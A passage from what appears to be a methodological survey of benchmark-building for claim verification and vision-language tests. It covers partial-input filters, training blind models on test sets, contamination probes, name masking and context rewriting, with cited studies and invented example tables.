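A claim-only filter can also keep items that are trivial to solve with the full input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this with altered versions of SNLI. They copied each hypothesis three times, once for each label, and replaced each copy's premise with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance on this dataset because each hypothesis appears equally often with every label. A model that also sees the premise can score 100% by reading that one word.

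A premise-only baseline would detect that trick, so they designed another that neither baseline could detect. They added a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. If the premise has code word A, then B in the hypothesis means entailment, D means neutral and F means contradiction. If the premise has C, then D means entailment, F means neutral and B means contradiction. A third premise word, E, shifts the meanings again. Neither word predicts the label by itself, but a model can learn the nine combinations without understanding the sentences.

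Word overlap could have the same effect in a claim-verification benchmark. These invented items use two claims about the Tarn Island ferry, each with one context that supports it and one that refutes it:

| Claim | Context | Claim words found in the context | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry stopped running in January. | The ferry stopped running in January after a storm damaged the pier. | 6 of 6 | Supported |
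| The ferry stopped running in January. | Boats crossed every day that winter. | 0 of 6 | Refuted |
| The ferry raised its fares in March. | The ferry raised its fares in March to pay for fuel. | 7 of 7 | Supported |
| The ferry raised its fares in March. | Ticket prices stayed flat all year. | 0 of 7 | Refuted |

A claim-only model that gives each claim a fixed verdict gets half of these right. A program that answers "supported" whenever most of the claim's words appear in the context gets all four. The program would get the first item wrong if its context were "The ferry has never stopped running in January", which contains all six of the claim's words but refutes it. Without contexts like that, the benchmark would pass the claim-only test but still reward word matching.

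Feng and colleagues also looked for such patterns in the real SNLI data. A BERT model scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model had missed. In one of these items, the hypothesis was that a young boy was crying, and the added noun was "camera". People usually smile at cameras, and similar training items with that word were contradictions, so the model got the item right without the rest of the premise. The full premise raised accuracy to 88.3%, so most of the hard items that BERT could solve needed more than this one noun.

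Direct matching is common in current claim-verification datasets. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on items from nine datasets. Most explanations relied on a passage that directly stated or contradicted the claim. Step-by-step checks made up less than 1% of cases in every dataset. They analysed only explanations that reached the recorded label, which excluded about a fifth of the items and probably many of the harder ones.

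They also trained a small verifier and classified its mistakes. On general claims, its most common error was to accept a claim because it shared words with the document, which happened on 5.3% of all items. A larger verifier made the opposite mistake when it rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C because the document gave the temperature as 212°F. Benchmark builders can easily test for this shortcut by running a word-overlap rule on the items that pass their filter.

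### Image-free filters

Researchers who test models on images have used partial-input filters the most, asking each question without its image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) describes the benchmark MMStar, for which eight language models attempted 22,401 questions without the images. The builders kept a question if no more than two of the eight models got it right. This rule is lenient, since it would keep 68% of four-option questions if all eight models guessed. It left 11,607 questions, from which human reviewers chose the final 1,500.

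The builders then tested 22 language models on MMStar without the images and found scores close to the 24.6% expected from random choice. This is hardly evidence for the eight models that did the filtering, because the filter limited them to an average of at most two correct answers in eight on the surviving questions. Their average could therefore not be much above 25%. The other 14 models are a fairer test. They averaged about 20%, and the best scored 26.4%, so the filter seems to have worked for them too. However, they were all fairly small, and some models refused to answer, which lowered their scores.

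*MMMU-Pro* removed questions that at least three of four text-only models answered correctly in more than five of ten attempts, then increased the number of options from four to ten. The 22 vision models tested scored an average of 5.3 points lower on the filtered four-option questions than on the original benchmark, and a further 12 points lower with ten options. The 5.3-point drop is only a rough measure of the filter's effect, because the subjects were also rebalanced and the questions reviewed by hand.

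Newer models can answer many of the questions that this filter kept. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave MMMU-Pro questions without the images to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The models got between 45% and 50% right, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. A filter only removes questions that the models used for filtering can answer, so it becomes less effective as later models learn more facts or see the questions in training.

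The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. Asadi and colleagues did not tell the models that the images were missing, and the models often described images that did not exist. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. A benchmark builder who tells the model that the context is missing may therefore find fewer compromised items than one who leaves it out without saying so.

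Asadi and colleagues turned the test into a filter called B-Clean, which removes a question if any of the models being compared answers it correctly without the image. It kept about a quarter of the questions in each benchmark. The table gives averages for the three models. The last column applies the formula from the worked example to each model, assuming that the kept questions are no harder to read and that the models fall back on their image-free answers whenever they fail.

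| Benchmark | Questions kept | No image, all questions | With image, all questions | With image, kept questions | Expected from the reversed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 47% | 75% | 69% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 44% | 70% | 44% | 45% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 40% | 65% | 20% | 40% |

On the medical questions, the reversed prior is enough to explain the whole fall. On MMMU-Pro, the models did much better than expected, perhaps because they relied less on their priors when they had the image, as RoBERTa did with the rewritten premises. On MicroVQA they did much worse than expected, at about chance for five options. Those 240 questions may be very difficult, but some may also have wrong answer keys. If the models can answer questions on the relevant biology, a filter that requires three failures will disproportionately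 keep questions with wrong keys, just as it does wrongly labelled claims. Asadi and colleagues report no relabelling that would show how many of the keys are wrong.

Asadi and colleagues read the fall in scores as evidence that answers without visual information had inflated the original results, and noted that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. Two models swapped places on each, but the new rankings are weak evidence because the gaps afterwards were only about 5 questions on MMMU-Pro and 10 on MedXpertQA-MM. They also caution against comparing the new scores with those of models that took no part in the filtering, since the filter has not removed the questions those models can answer without images.

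### Training a blind model on the benchmark

A model that is only prompted can miss patterns that it could learn by training on examples. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10 points on average. They had a large training set, but many benchmarks have only a test set.

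Cross-validation solves that problem. A builder divides the test set into parts, trains a blind model on all but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats this until every item has a score. *Text Takes Over* (2025) applies this approach to two datasets in which models identify a speaker's intention from words, sound and video. It uses three text-only models to find items whose words give the answer away. Removing these items left 505 examples in the smaller dataset and 4,192 in the larger one.

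In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) divided each benchmark into five parts and trained Qwen2-7B on the text of four at a time. A multiple-choice question's bias score is the probability the model gives to the recorded answer when that question is in the part left out of training. They compared the average bias score with the same model's score before training.

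| Benchmark, no images | Before training | After training on the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 |

Many questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench were generated from templates, which left strong patterns in the answers. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions where they are an option, and bookcases in none of 42. Only a model trained on the benchmark's questions can be expected to pick up these patterns. MMMU has few such patterns, but GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without images, presumably from knowledge. To find both kinds of shortcut, a benchmark builder therefore needs to test a model with broad knowledge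 as well as one trained on the questions.

Brown and colleagues then used hand-written rules to remove 54% of the VSI-Bench questions, targeting those whose answers these statistics made predictable. For a vision model they had trained on similar questions, the score without images fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and the score with images fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the widening depended on which questions were removed. An automatic method that removed the questions with the highest bias scores widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7. On MMMU, removing questions in this way had no more effect than removing them at random.

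The gap can widen even if the remaining questions test vision no better. In the worked example, the gap between the scores with and without context is 16 points on random items (76 minus 60) and 40 points on the model's own survivors (40 minus 0), although the model reads equally well in both cases. For VSI-Bench, the same formula roughly predicts that if the model extracted the right answer from the images equally often, the fall in its image-free score would widen the gap from 12.4 to about 15 points. That accounts for more than half of the increase, though the formula is less exact here because about half of the questions have numerical answers that can earn partial credit.

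With bias scores, a builder can remove only the most predictable questions instead of every question a blind model answers correctly. But removing only the highest-scoring questions leaves in those with misleading cues, so the reversed prior remains. Removing the lowest-scoring questions as well would reduce it. Brown and colleagues did not repeat their diagnosis on the pruned version of VSI-Bench, and they warn that pruning can create new patterns. They also found that Qwen2-7B and a simpler statistical model picked largely different questions for removal, so a benchmark filtered with one blind model may still contain many questions that another could answer.

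## Probes of what models remember

A claim-only filter relies on the model having to guess, but the model may remember the answer. It may know the facts behind the claim, as it would for the claim that Paris is the capital of France, or it may have memorized the benchmark's answer after seeing the item in training.

As the earlier arithmetic showed, a model's knowledge of the facts raises the share of wrong labels among the items that remain after filtering, while memorized answers reduce the number of remaining items without changing that share.

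### What models have seen in training

Tests for memorised benchmark items often hide part of an item and ask the model to fill it in. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports such a test on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The test flagged an average of 72.5% of the sampled questions across six models, compared with 5% for random guessing, and the paper concludes that the models had memorised most of them.

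A model can often fill a gap in a text it has never seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, hid one word in each of a set of language-inference items and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. On sentence-pair tasks, the model restored the exact word 43% to 70% of the time, mostly by copying it from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%.

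They also searched the public training data of the OLMo models for text from two inference benchmarks. They found the premises of 72% of items in the first round of ANLI, which uses Wikipedia passages, and of 21% of items in MNLI. They found only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses from either benchmark. If claim benchmarks built on Wikipedia follow the same pattern, models will often have stored the facts but not the labels, which is the worse case for a filter because it raises label noise.

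A model doesn't necessarily use a text that was in its training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed or shuffled words in the items and compared how much accuracy fell for premises that were in the training data and for premises that weren't. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

A high score on damaged or partial input can also come from wording alone. The same researchers assembled 368 new items that no model could have seen, some in MNLI's style and some without its telltale cues. When they removed the nouns, all eight language models they tested kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the others. A builder therefore can't assume that a good claim-only score on an old benchmark comes from memory.

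### Masking names in real-world claims

A model can know a lot and still have a claim-only score near the majority baseline. When Lu and Setiawan tested Qwen3-14B on AVeriTeC claims without evidence, its accuracy was 0.710, only slightly above the 0.679 it would have achieved by always answering "refuted".

Masking the names lowered that accuracy by only 0.032, because the model lost about 238 correct verdicts on supported claims but gained about 158 on refuted ones.

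Masking removes information as well as cues that could trigger memory, so even a model that remembered nothing would probably show some loss. Lu and Setiawan therefore repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in December 2017, before the dates of 97.5% of the claims. They also tested phi-4, a newer model from a different family than Qwen3-14B. The last two columns show how much masking lowered the probability that each model assigned to "true".

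| Model | Supported claims recognised, names shown | Names masked | Fall in probability, true claims | Fall in probability, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.421 | 0.131 | 0.279 | 0.089 |
| phi-4 | 0.277 | 0.039 | 0.250 | 0.075 |
| GPT-2-XL | 0.394 | 0.686 | −0.087 | −0.096 |

When the names were removed, GPT-2-XL moved towards "true" and the newer models moved towards "false". The newer models lost about three times as much confidence on true claims as on false ones. Different default answers could explain the opposite shifts but not this gap, because a default should affect true and false claims about equally, as it did for GPT-2-XL. The names must therefore have been helping the newer models recognise which claims were true.

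Lu and Setiawan attribute most of Qwen3-14B's drop in recall to remembered outcomes. GPT-2-XL is an imperfect control, though, because it is a much weaker model and may have known less about the people and places in the claims. The comparison therefore can't fully separate memory of an event from background knowledge, but for a filter, both count as knowledge of the facts.

Qwen3-14B's unmasked recall is 0.421 for supported claims and 0.846 for refuted ones. With these values, the enrichment formula implies that wrong labels survive the filter about 1.5 times as often as right ones among items recorded as supported (0.846/0.579), and about 2.7 times as often among items recorded as refuted (0.421/0.154).

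These ratios assume that the model's correct verdicts come from facts it has learned. AVeriTeC takes its claims from published fact-checks, so the model may instead have memorised the fact-checkers' verdicts. If the model repeats those verdicts even when they are wrong, the ratios move towards one. Testing this would require a set of AVeriTeC claims with corrected labels.

Memory can also make it hard to tell whether a system uses its evidence. Lu and Setiawan trained a small classifier on Qwen3-14B's internal activations, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.626 from the claims alone and 0.607 with evidence published before each claim. But without additional training, the model's accuracy on 2,513 claims rose from 75.3% with no evidence to 84.4% with everything the benchmark supplied, though some of that evidence dated from after the claim.

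### Claims published after training

A benchmark builder could try to stop a model from answering from memory by using claims that appeared after its training ended. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, tested this with ClaimReview2025Q4, a set of 901 claims that fact-checkers reviewed and published between October and December 2025.

Six models each wrote a fact-checking article about every claim from memory. GPT-4o-mini then extracted the pieces of evidence from the model's article and from the human fact-checker's. A program paired the two sets one to one to maximise their total similarity, then divided that total by the number of pieces in the human article. This score penalises a model for missing evidence but doesn't reward it for writing more.

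The researchers measured similarity in three ways, one based mainly on matching words and two on meaning. They called a claim potentially contaminated if it passed the threshold on all three. The share of such claims ranged from 17.09% for GPT-5.2 to 29.30% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

One flagged claim was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. The claim dates from December 2025, but the event happened in Scarborough in 2022 and the BBC reported it at the time. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. A model can combine his birth year, 2006, with the minimum age for senators, 30, and work out that he would be ineligible. His ineligibility doesn't prove that he made no announcement, but it makes the claim unlikely enough for a model to reject it without evidence.

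The flagged share is only a rough estimate of what models know. Two annotators judged 180 of the claims, and the researchers set the thresholds for the two meaning-based measures to match those judgements as closely as possible. Even so, the measures agreed with the annotators on only 75.6% and 82.2% of the claims. The test also flagged more claims for GPT-4o-mini (22.97%) than for GPT-5.2, although GPT-4o-mini's training data ends in October 2023, nearly two years earlier than GPT-5.2's. Many of the facts were probably old enough for both models to know, but the scores may also reflect how closely each model's writing resembles a fact-check.

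He and colleagues then had each model check the claims with web search. All six scored higher on the claims that the test had flagged for them, by 2.22 to 11.34 macro-F1 points. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest gap, scoring 61.22 on flagged claims and 49.88 on the rest. The researchers interpret the higher scores as inflation caused by contamination. The two groups of claims were similar in topic and style, but evidence about well-documented events may be easier to find online, regardless of what the model remembers.

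For a stricter test, they kept only the claims that stayed below every threshold for all six models. That left 154 of the 901 claims, of which 105 were refuted, 30 lacked enough evidence and 19 were supported. The best macro-F1 on this set was 55.93. One third of each model's score depends on its results for the 19 supported claims, so small differences between models mean little.

He and colleagues measured what a model could recall, while a claim-only filter checks only whether the model's verdict matches the label. Comparing the model's evidence with a human-written article avoids giving credit for lucky guesses, but it may still favour wrong labels, because a model with the right facts will match a mistaken article less closely. It also requires a human-written article for every claim, which most benchmarks don't have.

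### How a filtered set ages

A filter removes claims based on what its own models have memorized. CoverBench's two seed models date from 2024, and later models may have memorized the facts behind many of the claims that those two got wrong. Newer models have scored above chance on FEVEROUS claims without seeing the evidence, and FEVEROUS supplied about a sixth of CoverBench. The builder can filter again with a stronger model, but each round has a drawback.

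This example uses an invented pool of 10,000 claims, split evenly between the two verdicts, with 5% of the labels wrong. Three models filter the pool in turn. Each can recall everything the previous one could and more, and guesses the rest. The table compares the results if the models have learned the facts with the results if they have memorized the labels.

| Filter | Share of pool remembered | Claims left, facts known | Wrong labels | Claims left, answers stored | Wrong labels |
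|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10,000 | 5% | 10,000 | 5% |
| 2024 model | 10% | 4,550 | 6% | 4,500 | 5% |
| Stronger model | 40% | 1,625 | 12% | 1,500 | 5% |
| Strongest model | 70% | 538 | 34% | 375 | 5% |

Without the context, the 2024 model gets every claim in its own filtered set wrong. The stronger model would get 64% of them right if it had learned the facts, or 67% if it had memorized the answers. Filtering again with the stronger model removes the claims it answers from memory, but also half of the claims it answers at random. If the models have learned the facts, mislabelled claims about those facts survive every round, because each model's correct answer differs from the wrong label.

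The builder would do better to filter the original pool once with the strongest model. If that model had memorized the facts behind 70% of the claims, this would leave 1,850 claims instead of 538, with 23% of the labels wrong instead of 34%. Filtering once avoids two rounds of lucky guesses, but the share of wrong labels would still be more than four times the original level.

Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) found a similar problem with *BioStudyBench*, which asks AI agents to reproduce the findings of biomedical studies from public data. They used studies published between July and September 2026, after the reported training cutoffs of the models they tested. Given only the research question, GPT-6 Sol still predicted the direction and statistical significance of 83% of the findings that reported an effect.

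Li and colleagues gave lower scores to studies whose findings GPT-6 Sol had predicted, and a further review left 35 of 2,131 studies. They built the final benchmark from 25 of these. Eight models then passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks without any data. Some passes may be lucky guesses, but models could clearly reach some of the answers from prior knowledge. Li and colleagues also note that the benchmark will stop being separate from training data as training cutoffs move past September 2026.

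Their screen would also have changed the mix of findings. GPT-6 Sol matched only 16% of the findings that reported no effect, because it usually predicted an effect. These null findings were about 6% of the scorable findings but would be about 23% of the model's failures. The failures would also include effects the model did not predict, some of which may be errors in the original papers. PubMedQA, which supplied 16% of CoverBench, draws on the same kind of research, so a strong model could probably predict many of its answers without having memorized them.

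### Rewriting the context

A builder can also change the context so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *LASTINGBENCH* for four sets of questions about long texts. They used DeepSeek-R1 to find items that might depend on memory and located the passages that held the answer. They then had a model write several false versions, in one example changing "Dubai" to "Mars".

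To choose among the versions, they measured how much each one lowered the question's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. They took a large drop as a sign that the passage strongly contradicted the model's knowledge. But a passage could also lower the perplexity just by being relevant to the question, so this method may not select the strongest contradictions.

The method revised 61% to 81% of the items in each dataset. These figures probably overstate how many items depended on memory. In a separate test on three of the datasets, none of nine models answered more than 41% of the questions correctly without the context. The method also flagged an item when DeepSeek-R1 failed a reworded version, and some of those failures may have been ordinary mistakes.

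Scores usually fell after the rewriting, though a few rose. GPT-4o's share of exact answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, fell from 0.69 to 0.45. When Fang and colleagues used a random alternative answer instead of a deliberate contradiction, the share fell to 0.49, so most of the drop came from changing the answer rather than from choosing a contradictory one. The models may have been relying on memory, but rewriting can also make a text harder to follow or inconsistent with unchanged passages.

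*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) found that models were more likely to accept a statement that their training data probably contained, whatever the premise said. Newer models are better at following a text that contradicts what they remember, in at least one setting. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three commercial models short texts about ordinary people who shared the names of 995 public figures. When a text stated a job, age or country different from the public figure's, none of the models gave the public figure's details.

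Their texts may have been an easy case, since a plumber in Winnipeg can share an actor's name without contradicting anything the model knows. A text that says the capital of France is Lyon does contradict what the model knows. Such a text would still be useful for a claim benchmark, especially if the builder also kept the original, so that a model couldn't succeed by always reversing the verdict it remembers.

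Rewriters should state the new fact instead of just deleting the old one. When Wang and Song left the details out, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than for invented names. Of the labels it filled in from memory, 98.6% were true of the famous person, but the text supported none of them. A model could make the same mistake with a claim that is true in the world but missing from its context.

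### Asking the model what it knows

Asking the model why it gave its verdict takes much less work. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. GPT-4o-mini judged 800 false claims that another model had written about events after its training, and chose one of four bases for each verdict.

| Reported basis | Claims |
|---|---|
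| No reliable basis | 398 |
| General knowledge of the topic | 370 |
| Resemblance to a familiar conspiracy story | 31 |
| Recall of specific facts | 1 |

The events were new to the model, but it still reported general knowledge for nearly half of the claims. For example, rejecting a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips in people didn't require knowledge of its 2024 meeting.

This probe has an advantage over a claim-only filter because it doesn't use the recorded label. A builder could keep every claim for which the model reports no basis, whether or not the model's verdict matches the label. A lucky guess would then not remove a claim, and the rule couldn't directly select for wrong labels.

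The answers are only the model's own reports, but they do seem to carry some information. When Guo and colleagues had the same model rate how believable claims were on a seven-point scale, it rated true claims 1.27 points above the false ones for which it had reported general knowledge. The gap was only 0.28 points for false claims with no reported basis.

However, Li and colleagues found that a model can predict findings it reports not knowing. GPT-6 Sol marked 85% of the biomedical findings as unknown, but it correctly predicted 81% of the effects among them. It may have had no memory of the papers but enough knowledge of the subject to predict their results. A builder using this probe should therefore also check the model's verdicts on the claims it marks as unknown. If those verdicts match the labels more often than expected by chance, some of the claims aren't intractable.

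### Masked names and new contexts

Masking names also takes little effort, but a builder has to mask them in the finished benchmark as well as in the filter run. Otherwise the filter would test models on anonymous claims, while the benchmark would give later models the names that help them remember. The context needs the same placeholders as the claim, so that a model can match the people and places in the two.

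Some knowledge remains even after masking. The masked recalls from Lu and Setiawan give ratios of about 1.1 for claims recorded as supported and 2.1 for those recorded as refuted, compared with 1.5 and 2.7 before masking. The masking software also makes mistakes. It replaced "COVID-19" with a placeholder for a person and found no names in 241 of the 2,795 claims.

Masking can also remove legitimate evidence. Wang and Song found that it stopped GPT-5.6 Luna from filling in remembered details but made gender harder to label, since a first name is often a reasonable clue. Claims about tables of numbers would probably lose less evidence. The Tarn Island ferry claim, for example, is just as easy to check when the island's name is masked.

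New contexts address memorisation more directly, provided that the facts are new as well as the publication date. For their 368 items, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and excluded any that shared a run of 13 words with OLMo's training data. Two language models wrote the hypotheses and fourteen volunteers labelled the items. The researchers kept an item only if every volunteer's label matched the intended one and nobody had flagged a problem. This should give unusually clean labels, but it takes a lot of work for a small set that later models may see in training. Fang and colleagues rejected constantly replacing items in this way as too expensive.

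Very detailed public data may stay useful for longer. Theologitis and colleagues reported a near-chance score for claims about large databases, which suggests that a model can know a subject well without remembering the figures needed for a particular claim. A builder could also invent the data, as with the ferry table, so that general knowledge could not settle the claim.

Even when the data is invented, models can store the answers once the items are public. *WinoWhat* (2025) notes that the test labels of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, were kept private for this reason. Keeping labels private makes it harder for a model to store the answers, but it also prevents outside researchers from finding errors in the labels.
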